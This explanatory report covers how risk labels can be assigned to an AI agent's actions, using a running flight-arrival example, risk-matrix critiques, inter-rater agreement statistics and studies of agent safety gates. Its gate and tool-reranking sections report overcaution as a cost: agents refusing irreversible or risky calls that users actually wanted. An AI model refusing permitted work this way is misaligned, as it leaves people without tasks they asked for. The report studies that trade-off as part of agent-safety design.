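# Labelling an agent's possible actions by how risky they are

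## What risk labels are for, and the example used throughout

A risk label is one of an ordered set of categories, from extremely safe to extremely risky, assigned to an action before an agent takes it. The agent may be a person, an adviser acting for a client, or an AI system that books flights and moves money with little supervision. The agent can use the labels to choose actions that suit the risk tolerance of the person it acts for, such as keeping to safe actions for a cautious client.

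To choose well for a client, an assistant needs to know how much risk the client accepts as well as what the client wants. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at Restaurant A, a fashionable place that takes no reservations, more than twice as much as dinner at Restaurant B, a mediocre place that does. Both put their chance of a table at A at about 50%. Nate tries to get a table at A, while Kate books B. Neither has made a mistake about the food or the odds, so an assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not tell which restaurant to choose for each of them.

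Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep Kate's caution separate from her utilities, the numbers that measure how much she values each outcome. One could instead include it in her utilities, on the grounds that she values reliability and Nate does not, so the two don't want the same things. To show why they keep caution separate, Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who is indifferent to risk but dislikes the food at A. He books B, as Kate does. But if both were offered a guaranteed table at A, Kate should take it and Tate should stay with B. An assistant that had stored only "prefers B" for Kate would wrongly keep her at B.

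There is also evidence that values alone cannot explain what people choose. In a pair of choices that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade of an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people refuse it when they would otherwise be certain of $1 million, but accept it when they would otherwise have only an 11% chance. If each sum of money has the same value in every gamble, those values alone cannot explain both choices.

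### The 2024 proposal

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways a developer could fit an agent to its user's attitude to risk. A "proxy" agent copies its own user's attitude, so someone has to measure that attitude in detail. An "off-the-shelf tool" is chosen from a menu of ready-made agents whose attitudes the developer has already set. They lean towards the off-the-shelf approach, partly because people's answers to hypothetical gambles change with how the experimenter asks the question, which makes detailed measurements look more exact than they are.

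Their scheme for the menu begins with a single question from survey research in economics: how willing are you to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing)? Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, analysed the answers of about 22,000 people living in Germany. The answers covered the whole scale. The most common was 5, and roughly 7% of people chose 0.

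The developer then sorts users into five classes by their answers and matches each class to an agent with a corresponding risk profile, meaning the amount of risk that the agent is set to take for that user. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the classes with the time at which a person turns up for an international flight:

| Class | Answer (0–10) | Example behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | Arrive 6 hours ahead |
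| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | Arrive 4 hours ahead |
| Default (average aversion) | 4–6 | Arrive 3 hours ahead |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | Arrive 2 hours ahead |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | Arrive 1 hour ahead |

The middle class, "default", stands for the average person's attitude to risk, which is cautious rather than neutral. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants, depending on the condition, chose cautiously and 13–29% chose neutrally. An agent that always chose the action with the best average result would therefore be bolder than most of its users, so a "default" agent should give up some average gain for safety.

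The last step is to label the candidate actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, so that each profile has a set of behaviours to go with it. Clatterbuck and colleagues name two sources for the labels. Experts could write them for the developer to hard-code, or the labels could come from data. They give two examples of the second approach. A developer might rank actions by relative risk premium, which is roughly the share of the average result that a person would give up to remove the uncertainty. Or the developer might rank actions by which part of the range of outcomes the decision is based on, where the most cautious action is the one chosen by assuming a result from the worst 5%.

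The report discusses labelling in only one paragraph. It does not derive the arrival times in the table from any of these sources, includes no test of the labels, and closes by calling for more research on the whole classification scheme. The proposal is therefore best read as an incomplete sketch, because it explains how to sort people but says much less about how to sort actions.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu of labelled investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In a hypothetical run over 1970–2014, the conservative portfolio, with 30% stocks, returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while the aggressive one, with 80% stocks, returned 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A saver can see from these figures what "conservative" and "aggressive" mean, but most actions an agent might take have no such record.

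### Why label actions at all

Results from several groups suggest that an agent's attitude is hard to set and hard to rely on, so giving it the right attitude and letting it choose freely may not be simpler than labelling its actions.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a later Rethink Priorities study co-written by Clatterbuck, measured the attitudes to risk that AI models already have. Models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, first with bare numbers and then in realistic settings such as medicine, farming and pensions. Most of the newer models stayed close to neutral almost regardless of the setting, so by default they would choose for Kate as if she were Nate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, mostly computed the average result of each option and took the higher one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the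 leading models and was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios.

One measurement isn't enough to establish a model's attitude to risk. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models in that test became more cautious. The researchers also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does when it takes real actions.

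Instructions only partly control an agent's attitude to risk. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), a study of AI agents that pick shares, an agent given a risk-averse prompt recommended selling a company that it recommended buying under a risk-neutral prompt. But a risk-seeking prompt produced nearly the same output as the neutral one, and the researchers dropped it. A developer who wrote five prompts for five classes of user might therefore end up with fewer than five distinguishable agents. Users also struggle to put their own attitudes into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an AI agent correctly predicted 74% of a person's new risky choices from their past choices, compared with 71% from instructions they had written. Training the model is another option, but it takes more work. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes ways to adjust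 a model until its choices match a target that the developer has calibrated by surveying the user.

Risk labels apply to an agent's actions rather than its disposition, so a developer can use them to restrict what the agent may do even when its disposition is a poor fit for the user. A person can also read a label and dispute it before the agent acts, which is harder to do with a disposition inside a trained model. However, someone has to label the actions correctly.

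### What goes into a label

Each label applies to a candidate action, which is one specific thing the agent could do now, with its details fixed. "Arrive three hours before this flight" is a candidate action, but "Be careful about flights" is too general because it covers many actions with different risks. For a software agent, a candidate action might be one call to one tool with particular arguments. The arguments matter because the same command can delete a temporary file or a customer database, depending on the name it is given.

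Each candidate action has an outcome distribution, which lists its possible results and the probability of each. This report often summarises that distribution with an expected value or a quantile. The expected value is the average result, with each result weighted by its probability. A quantile marks a position in the list when the results are ordered from worst to best. The 5% quantile is the first result *x* in that order for which the chance of getting *x* or worse is at least 5%.

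Expected value looks like the natural basis for a label, and it fails at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues give these two bets on a fair coin:

- Bet A pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails.
- Bet B pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails.

The expected value of Bet A is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The expected value of Bet B is 0.5 × 1,000,010 − 0.5 × 1,000,001, which is also 4.5. A labeller using only the average would have to give both bets the same label, although Bet B has a 50% chance of a loss that would ruin most people. The 5% quantile is −1 for Bet A and −1,000,001 for Bet B, so it distinguishes them.

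Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, ranks actions only by their average utility. On this theory the two bets are equally good, provided the numbers measure how much the outcomes are worth to the person and not just sums of money. Its defenders argue that this ranking follows from basic axioms of rational preference, or that people who choose this way do better in the long run. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether the defenders are right, but argue that real people seldom choose this way and that an agent acting for real people has to take account of how they do choose. That seems enough to justify labelling, since even a user who accepts the theory can reasonably want to know that Bet B might cost her a million before her agent accepts it.

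A third bet from the same source shows why "risky" needs a definition. Bet C is a draw from a million balls, one of which pays about 5.5 million, while every other ball loses 1. Its expected value is again 4.5. Its results are spread far more widely than Bet A's, and the player is almost sure to lose, but the worst possible result in both bets is a loss of 1. Someone who measures risk by spread will label Bet C as far riskier, while someone who looks only at the worst result will label the two alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on the second concern, the wish to avoid bad outcomes, though they acknowledge others, such as a dislike of not knowing the odds. Any method of labelling has to choose what counts as risk, whether or not it states that choice.

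### The flight

The question of when to leave for the airport was an example in decision theory well before the 2024 table. Smithsonian magazine's *If You've Never Missed a Flight, You're Probably Wasting Your Time* traces the idea to the economist George Stigler and describes a version by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Ellenberg counts an hour of waiting as a loss of 1 unit of utility and a missed flight as a loss of 6. A traveller who arrives 2 hours ahead misses 2% of flights, one who arrives 1.5 hours ahead misses 5%, and one who arrives 1 hour ahead misses 15%. Counting both waiting and missed flights, the average losses are 2.12, 1.8 and 1.9 units, so arriving 1.5 hours ahead is the best of the three.

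Suppose instead that missing a flight counts as a loss of 50 units, a figure the magazine also suggests. The average losses become 3, 4 and 8.5, and arriving two hours early is now best. The traveller's attitude to risk is the same, but she has more to lose. An early arrival can therefore reflect high stakes, a cautious temperament, or both, so a worked example has to hold one of them fixed. Clatterbuck and colleagues hold the stakes fixed by using two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting equally and hate missing flights equally, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one.

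The example used in the rest of this report does the same with prices. All its figures are invented. The trip is worth $1,000 to the traveller. Each hour she arrives early costs her $20 in time. If she misses the flight, she still makes the trip, but the new ticket and the disruption cost her $600. Her candidate actions are the five arrival times from the 2024 table, and each has only two possible results. If she arrives three hours early, she has a 98% chance of catching the flight, which leaves her with $1,000 − $60 = $940, and a 2% chance of missing it, which leaves her with $340. The expected value is 0.98 × $940 + 0.02 × $340 = $928.

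| Hours ahead | Chance of missing the flight | Result if she catches it | Result if she misses it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $980 | $380 | $800 |
| 2 | 8% | $960 | $360 | $912 |
| 3 | 2% | $940 | $340 | $928 |
| 4 | 0.5% | $920 | $320 | $917 |
| 6 | 0.05% | $880 | $280 | $879.70 |

Waiting three hours has the highest average payoff. The third hour costs $20 and lowers the chance of a $600 loss by six percentage points, which is worth $36. A fourth hour would cost another $20 but lower the chance by only one and a half points, which is worth $9.

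The averages for two hours and four hours differ by just $5, but the traveller is sixteen times as likely to miss her flight if she picks two hours. In the 2024 table, those arrival times belong to users on opposite sides of the default class.

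## Writing labels from expert judgement

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested that experts could write risk labels for a developer to hard-code, but they did not describe how. The developer would naturally start by deciding exactly what to label, then choose the criteria and write out the levels with examples. Several people then label the same items independently. The developer measures how much they agree, settles the disputes and freezes the table of labels before the agent uses it. Several groups that study AI agents published such schemes in 2026, and their results show where this process tends to go wrong.

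### What gets the label

Labelling each of a software agent's tools once, from its name and description, would be quick but too coarse, because the risk of a call depends on its arguments. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, labels each complete call instead. In Younesi's system a small model on the user's own device proposes each step, and a gate decides whether to run the step or pass it to a stronger model. The gate takes into account which of four tiers the call belongs to:

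| Tier | Meaning | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads information and changes nothing | Search the calendar over a range of dates |
| R1 | Makes a small change that the user can reverse | Draft an email without sending it; rename one of the user's own files |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders see, or that affects money or privacy | Send an email to an outside recipient; reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees |
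| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file; delete a recurring event |

The tier depends on how easily someone could reverse the call and how much the call affects. A narrow search can be R0, while a bulk export through the same tool ranks higher. Similarly, a deletion with no filter is riskier than one with a narrow filter.

Nobody can list every call in advance, because the arguments vary without limit. The table therefore has to contain rules about arguments, such as "sending is R2 if the recipient is outside the organisation". Younesi used a fixed set of such rules to assign the tiers.

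Sometimes even a tool call's arguments are not enough to determine its risk. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks tool calls that would be hard to undo. It treats some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds, and the gate checks that condition against the current records. Suppose a customer can cancel a booking free of charge until midnight on Friday. Making the booking at noon on Friday is easy to reverse, but making it on Saturday with an identical call is costly to reverse. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) likewise rates an agent's phone calls by scenario, because the risk depends on how the agent came to place the call.

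The risk of an arrival time depends on circumstances too. Arriving two hours before departure may be plenty at a small airport on a quiet Tuesday but reckless at a large one in August with a bag to check. The five arrival times in the running example are all for one flight, with the airport, day and luggage fixed.

### Criteria about consequences

Most of the schemes for software agents judge an action by what it could do. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three criteria: how much the action affects, whether someone can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is. The lowest level, L1, is for read-only tools that access nothing sensitive. L2 covers minor reversible actions and access to non-sensitive personal data. L3 covers sensitive data and lasting changes to stored records, and L4 covers irreversible actions, security controls and system-level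 permissions. L5 is for large-scale harm, intrusion into a system or severe loss of privacy.

A single scale built from several criteria needs a rule for cases where they conflict. Read literally, this rubric puts every irreversible action at L4 or above, so deleting an empty scratch file would be rated as risky as switching off a security control. Labellers will disagree about the deletion, because some will follow the wording and others will find that rating absurd and choose a lower one.

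Kang and colleagues avoid the conflict by sorting actions into five tiers by reversibility alone. The tiers range from actions that another call undoes exactly to actions that use something up for good or have an effect outside the system. The middle of the range covers actions that someone can undo within limits and actions that someone can only compensate for, for example by paying a cancellation fee. This criterion is unusually easy to check, since a labeller who thinks an action is reversible should be able to name the call that reverses it.

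Kang and colleagues point out that their score measures how recoverable an action is, and that a recoverable action can still be unsafe or unauthorised. They tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. Four of the models scored higher with the gate on airline tasks, but five scored lower with it on retail tasks. Task scores don't directly measure harm prevented, so the gate may have stopped some serious mistakes that the scores don't reflect. Still, an agent that refuses every irreversible call will refuse some that the customer wanted.

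None of these criteria can separate the five arrival times. A missed flight costs the traveller $600 in every case, affects the same person and is equally hard to put right. The arrival times differ mainly in how likely she is to miss the flight, and a rubric about consequences does not include likelihood.

### Adding likelihood with a grid

The usual way to include likelihood is a risk matrix, a grid with categories of probability on one axis and categories of severity on the other. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* calls it one of the most widely used tools for assessing risk. Each category has a number, and the assessor multiplies the two numbers to get a score in the traditional version or adds them in others.

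Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the assessor cuts each into thirds, ranked 1, 2 and 3. Here are three actions:

| Action | Probability of loss | Size of loss | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Product of ranks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.116 |
| Y | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.317 |
| Z | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.218 |

X and Y tie when the assessor adds the ranks, although Y's expected loss is about 2.7 times as large. Z gets a lower sum than X even though its expected loss is nearly twice X's. Multiplying the ranks is worse, because it rates X as the riskiest of the three when X actually has the smallest expected loss.

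*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that ranks carry only an order. A rank of 3 is above a rank of 2, but the distance between them is undefined, so adding or multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. People readily make this mistake when labels such as "high" and "moderate" are given numbers, though they would never multiply the words themselves.

All five arrival times get the same score on this grid. The loss is $600 each time, and even the one-hour arrival, with a 30% chance of a missed flight, falls in the bottom third for probability.

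In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these failures mathematically. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill, so the matrix rates the first leak "medium" and the second "high", even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week and the second loses 10.

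Cox's strongest criticism is that a matrix can do worse than guessing when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the likelier losses are the smaller ones. For example, a two-by-two grid might split each scale at 0.5 and be used on a set of actions where the probability of a loss always equals 0.75 minus its size. An action with a loss of 0.6 then has a probability of 0.15 and an expected loss of 0.09. The grid rates it "medium" because only its loss is in the upper half. An action with a loss of 0.4 has a probability of 0.35, so it rates "low", but its expected loss is 0.14. Every "medium" action in this set has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. Using the grid to decide which of the two is worse would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this kind of correlation is common,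 since many situations mix frequent small losses with rare large ones. Many of an agent's actions on a mailbox or a database probably fit this pattern.

Six years after this criticism, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* looked for its influence on the public health literature and found little practical uptake. *The risk matrix approach*, written for people who draw up medical guidelines, concedes that matrices have poor resolution and can put risks in the wrong category. It uses a five-by-five grid to improve the resolution, and still finds matrices useful for weighing probability and impact together. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers the European Food Safety Authority's methods, credits matrices with making assessments more consistent and easier to follow. But it also cites a 2013 study in which different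 people using risk matrices reached vastly different ratings.

The grid itself causes errors, though some practitioners blame badly written categories. Better definitions would help with disagreement between users, but the scores in the table above are wrong even though its thirds have exact boundaries. More cells make the errors smaller without removing them. Cox asks people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper goes further and recommends estimating probabilities and losses directly. For labelling actions, Krisper seems to be right wherever experts can give even rough numbers, because anyone who can place a probability in the bottom third must already have some idea of what it is.

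### Writing the levels

A level is useful only if two people reading it would put the same actions in it. Krisper shows how easily this fails with an example from the international standard for safety in road vehicles. One category covers situations that occur "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers", and the next covers those that occur "once a month or more often for an average driver". A situation that arises six or eight times a year has no obvious place, and the two categories don't refer to the same drivers. Moving up or down a category can change the required safety level, and with it a large part of a product's development cost.

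An even number of levels forces labellers to lean one way, with no neutral middle to choose. Krisper also cites evidence that people avoid the ends of a scale, so labellers may hesitate to choose "extremely safe" or "extremely risky" even for actions that belong there. Krisper suggests adding a level beyond the most extreme one the developer needs.

For the flight, the levels can describe how much would have to go wrong before the traveller missed it. These definitions are invented, like the prices:

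| Label | Definition | Hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely safe | She catches the flight even after two serious delays, such as a closed motorway and a two-hour security queue | 6 |
| Safe | She catches it after any one serious delay | 4 |
| Moderate | She catches it after ordinary delays on the road, at bag drop and at security | 3 |
| Risky | She catches it after one ordinary delay but not after several | 2 |
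| Extremely risky | She catches it only if nothing goes wrong | 1 |

Someone who knows the airport could apply these definitions without estimating a probability. The definitions also separate all five arrival times, which the grid did not. But the labels are still only ranks. Moving from "risky" to "extremely risky" raises the chance of missing the flight by 22 percentage points, while moving from "extremely safe" to "safe" raises it by less than half a point. An agent that treated the steps as equal would badly misjudge how much the second and fifth hours affect that chance.

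### Measuring agreement

Labellers should work separately, because agreement reached after discussion doesn't show that they would have made the same judgements independently. The percentage of items on which they agree is the obvious measure, but it can be misleadingly high when nearly all the actions are harmless. Two people who label almost everything "safe" will almost always agree, whether or not they can recognise a risky action.

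Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters label 100 actions from each of two collections:

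| | Mostly harmless collection | Evenly mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first rater says risky | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says risky | 4 | 4 |
| Both say risky | 2 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the mostly harmless collection, each rater says "safe" 94 times. By chance, they would both say "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 of the actions and both say "risky" on 0.06 × 0.06, so they would agree on 88.7% of the actions. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The raw agreement is the same in both collections, but in the mostly harmless one the raters both call only two actions risky and disagree about eight others.

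With five ordered levels, a disagreement between L1 and L5 is worse than one between L1 and L2. Quadratically weighted kappa therefore weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two labels, so a gap of four levels counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also corrects for chance and works with more than two raters.

### The tool-labelling study

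Li and colleagues had three AI systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, label 6,108 tools from two public collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. Each system read every tool's name and description and assigned it one of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5. On Seal-Tools, where the descriptions follow a standard style, all three gave the same number for 84.4% of the tools, and alpha was 0.856. On UltraTool, which has more varied tools and vaguer descriptions, all three agreed on only 45.7%, and alpha was 0.523. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the measure is named, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67.

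AI systems that agree with each other may share the same mistakes, so Li and colleagues had a researcher label 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the final labels. The researcher's label matched the final one for 60.0% of the tools and was within one level for 77.3%. The two differed by at least two levels on the remaining tools, about 34 of them. Weighted kappa was 0.362.

A person who wrote L1 on every tool without reading anything would have matched the final labels about as often as the researcher's 60%, since 61.6% of the 6,108 labels are L1. That person's kappa would be 0, so the researcher's agreement with the labels was better than chance, but not by much. About two thirds of the tools come from Seal-Tools, where the three AI systems agreed well with each other, and a random sample should reflect that share. The systems' high agreement with each other evidently did not ensure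 that a person would agree with them.

Most of the larger disagreements were over tools whose descriptions didn't make clear whether they could reach personal, financial or health data. The researcher gave these tools the more cautious level. The arguments of an actual call would often show whether it reached such data, so part of the disagreement may come from labelling tools rather than individual calls. With only one human labeller, it is hard to tell whether the labels were too lenient or the researcher was too strict.

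Li and colleagues then put the labels to use. An agent with thousands of tools available sees only a short list for each request, so they trained one small model to predict a tool's relevance to the request and another to predict its risk label. They ranked the tools by

score = relevance − λ × risk

where λ sets how heavily risk counts. When they ranked UltraTool by relevance alone, tools at L3 or above took 18.8% of the places in the top five. With λ at 0.1 that fell to 13.8%, while a standard measure of how well the list matches the request slipped only from 0.558 to 0.551.

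Results got worse for requests that needed a risky tool. On UltraTool, the share of these requests with at least one needed risky tool in the top five dropped from 66.0% to 50.6%. On Seal-Tools, it dropped from 72.7% to 57.6%. The strictest version, which also smoothed scores between related tools and normally allowed only one tool at L3 or above in the list, lowered the UltraTool figure to 39.7%. The risk model takes the tool's description as input but not the request, so a file-deletion tool gets the same penalty whether or not the user asked to delete a file.

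The drop in risky tools from 18.8% to 13.8% also depends on the labels. Li and colleagues counted a tool as risky if its final label was L3 or above, but a human check had agreed only modestly with those labels. The formula treats the step from L1 to L2 as equal to the step from L4 to L5, and Krisper warns against this kind of arithmetic on ranks.

### A higher figure from human raters

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement between people. Raters read records of what AI agents had done and scored the risk of the tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (no material risk). When several people scored the same record, they gave the same risk score 91.5% of the time, but agreed on how helpful the agent had been only 49.6% of the time.

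Much of that 91.5% agreement probably arises because most records in the sample were harmless. An agent that refuses a request without making a risky call normally counts as safe, and 14 of the 17 systems in the benchmark were rated safe on more than 90% of the tasks. Two raters who each gave a 3 to 95% of the records and a 0 to a random 5%, without reading any of them, would agree about 90.5% of the time. The raters' agreement with the benchmark's automatic judge was also highest on openly harmful requests, at 99.4% within one point, and agents are most likely to refuse these outright. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yang and colleagues give raw percentages and no kappa for the repeated human ratings.

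In the same data, counting scores within one point of each other as a match raises the agreement rate only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements were at least two points apart on a four-point scale. If the raters had been placing records along a gradual scale, most disagreements should have been between neighbouring scores. Instead, they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a record contained a serious risk at all, which is the disagreement that matters most for an agent.

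Yang's raters had an advantage over Li's labellers because they could see the calls, the arguments and the results. That may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and samples were too different for the two percentages to be compared.

### Settling disputes and freezing the table

Li and colleagues accepted a level when all three AI systems agreed on it and took the median when the votes differed by one. They reviewed the remaining 777 tools, about 13% of the total, themselves. This saves a lot of work, but taking the median counts labelling an action too low as no worse than labelling it too high. A developer who prefers unnecessary confirmation requests to a lost database could take the highest vote instead, though the agent would get less done.

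A dispute may also mean that the entry is badly specified. If one labeller assumed that an email would stay inside the company and another assumed that it would not, the entry should be split in two. Kang and colleagues keep disputed entries out of their gate's calculations, along with entries that an AI model has drafted and no person has approved. The gate refuses a call when it can't find a complete way to undo it, so a missing entry leads to a refusal.

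The developer should then finalize the table before measuring how the agent performs. Otherwise, the developer may relabel whatever actions the agent got wrong, and the test would no longer measure its performance. Younesi fixed the tiers in advance for this reason. Kang and colleagues also planned to use fixed weights, but they did not keep an independently archived record of the version used in each run. A dated copy of the table would have been enough for an outsider to confirm that the weights stayed fixed, which is not possible now.

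Younesi's test found no clear benefit from the tiers. When the gate passed the same share of steps to the stronger model, the agent completed 82.7% of tasks with or without the tiers. It took wrong actions at R2 or above on 3.8% of steps with the tiers and 5.8% without, a difference of one step out of 52. The test also contained no R3 actions, so it provides no evidence about the calls for which labels matter most. Checking whether labels match what happens requires a larger test against recorded outcomes.

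### Asking experts for numbers

When a label depends on a probability, the developer can ask the experts for the probability itself. People are often overconfident in their estimates, and the most senior person in a meeting can lead everyone else to the same answer. Structured elicitation methods are used to limit both problems.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every quantity, including some whose true values the organiser knows and the expert does not. For the flight, a test question might ask how long the average passenger queued at security last Friday. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in ten will fall outside the range between their 5% and 95% quantiles. An expert whose ranges miss eight true values out of twenty is overconfident and gets little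 or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ones. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the results on the others. On a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges, the weighted estimates beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. They did so because their ranges were narrower, but the simple average was better calibrated. This is a drawback for labelling risky actions, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the bad outcomes.

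The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", relies on discussion instead of test questions. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses why they differ. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the organiser averages these. In a 2018 trial, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual estimates, and the estimates improved after discussion, partly because people discovered they had read the questions differently.

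Both sets of results concern numbers that someone could later check, so they support asking experts how often a traveller who arrives two hours before this flight will miss it. They are weaker evidence that the same experts would agree on whether to call that arrival "risky", though it would be easy to use the second round of private answers when people assign labels.

### When to hard-code labels

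Hand-written labels work best when there are few actions. People can label five arrival times or twenty office tools in an afternoon and discuss each label. For 6,108 tools, Li and colleagues had AI systems vote on the labels and personally reviewed only the widest disagreements.

Expert labels also make sense when there is little data. An organisation may have no record of an agent wiping a production database, but it shouldn't wait for that to happen before labelling the action. An expert who knows there is no backup can label it correctly without a past incident.

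The need for an audit is another good reason to write labels by hand. Kang and colleagues write their table by hand so that people can inspect its assumptions, and each refusal traces back to a particular entry. They add that writing the entries carefully doesn't make them correct. An auditor will also want to know why each action belongs at its level, so each entry should include a sentence explaining this.

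Hard-coded labels work less well when missing the flight costs some travellers more than others, because the definitions above depend only on how much can go wrong on the way to the airport. If missing the flight cost a traveller $6,000 instead of $600, arriving two hours ahead would still be labelled "risky" and arriving four hours ahead "safe". An expert could write a second table for her, and a third for someone who can take the next flight free of charge, but with many users it becomes easier to estimate the outcomes and compute the labels from them.

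## Estimating what each action could lead to

To compute labels, a developer needs an outcome distribution for every candidate action. The running example assumed five such distributions. For a real flight, someone has to estimate how often travellers who arrive at each time miss it, and how much missing it costs them.

### Choices to make before collecting data

The developer first has to choose the evaluator, the person or utility function whose gains and losses count. So far the traveller has borne every cost herself. If her employer instead pays $450 of the $600 when she misses a flight, she loses only $150. Arriving two hours ahead is then worth $960 − 0.08 × $150 = $948 to her on average, and arriving three hours ahead is worth $937. Two hours is now her best choice, although three hours is still best for her and her employer together.

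The results also need a common unit. A developer can compare an hour of waiting with a missed flight in dollars, but only after someone has put a price on the hour. If the developer recorded only delays at the destination, waiting at the airport would not count, and arriving six hours before the flight would look best.

The period over which outcomes are counted matters because small chances accumulate. A traveller who always arrives four hours ahead has a 0.5% chance of missing any one flight, but a 9.5% chance of missing at least one in twenty. The 5% quantile is therefore a caught flight for a single trip, but includes a missed flight for twenty trips. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software agent's action can appear safe at one step and lead to irreversible harm several steps later. A developer who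 counts only what happens before the call returns will miss that harm.

Gains and losses also depend on the starting point. The running example compares each result with not making the trip, which is worth $0, so a traveller who arrives three hours ahead and misses her flight still gains $340. If she instead takes it for granted that she will arrive three hours ahead and catch the flight, her starting point is $940, and the same missed flight is a loss of $600. Arriving four hours ahead and catching the flight changes from a gain of $920 to a loss of $20.

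Moving the starting point subtracts the same amount from every result, so it doesn't change which action has the highest expected value, but it can change other scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, describe a family of risk measures that count results above a baseline as gains and results below it as losses, and adjust the probabilities of each separately. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's measured attitudes to risk also shift with the point they see as dividing gains from losses. The relative risk premium depends on the starting point because it divides by the expected value. For the three-hour arrival, the expected value is $928 from the first starting point and −$12 from the second, and a premium expressed as a share of −$12 has no useful meaning.

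### Records of past actions

The obvious evidence is what happened when people took the same action before, but records cover only the actions that somebody chose to take. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. An agent's logs similarly lack outcomes for calls that a gate blocked or a user declined.

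The people who took an action may also have faced easier circumstances than those who avoided it. Suppose a developer has records of 2,000 trips, half of them on mornings with a traffic warning. The travellers saw the warnings. On clear mornings 90% of them arrived two hours ahead and the rest four hours ahead, while on mornings with a warning the shares were reversed. These figures are invented too:

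| Morning | Hours ahead | Trips | Missed flights | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Warning | 2 | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Clear | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
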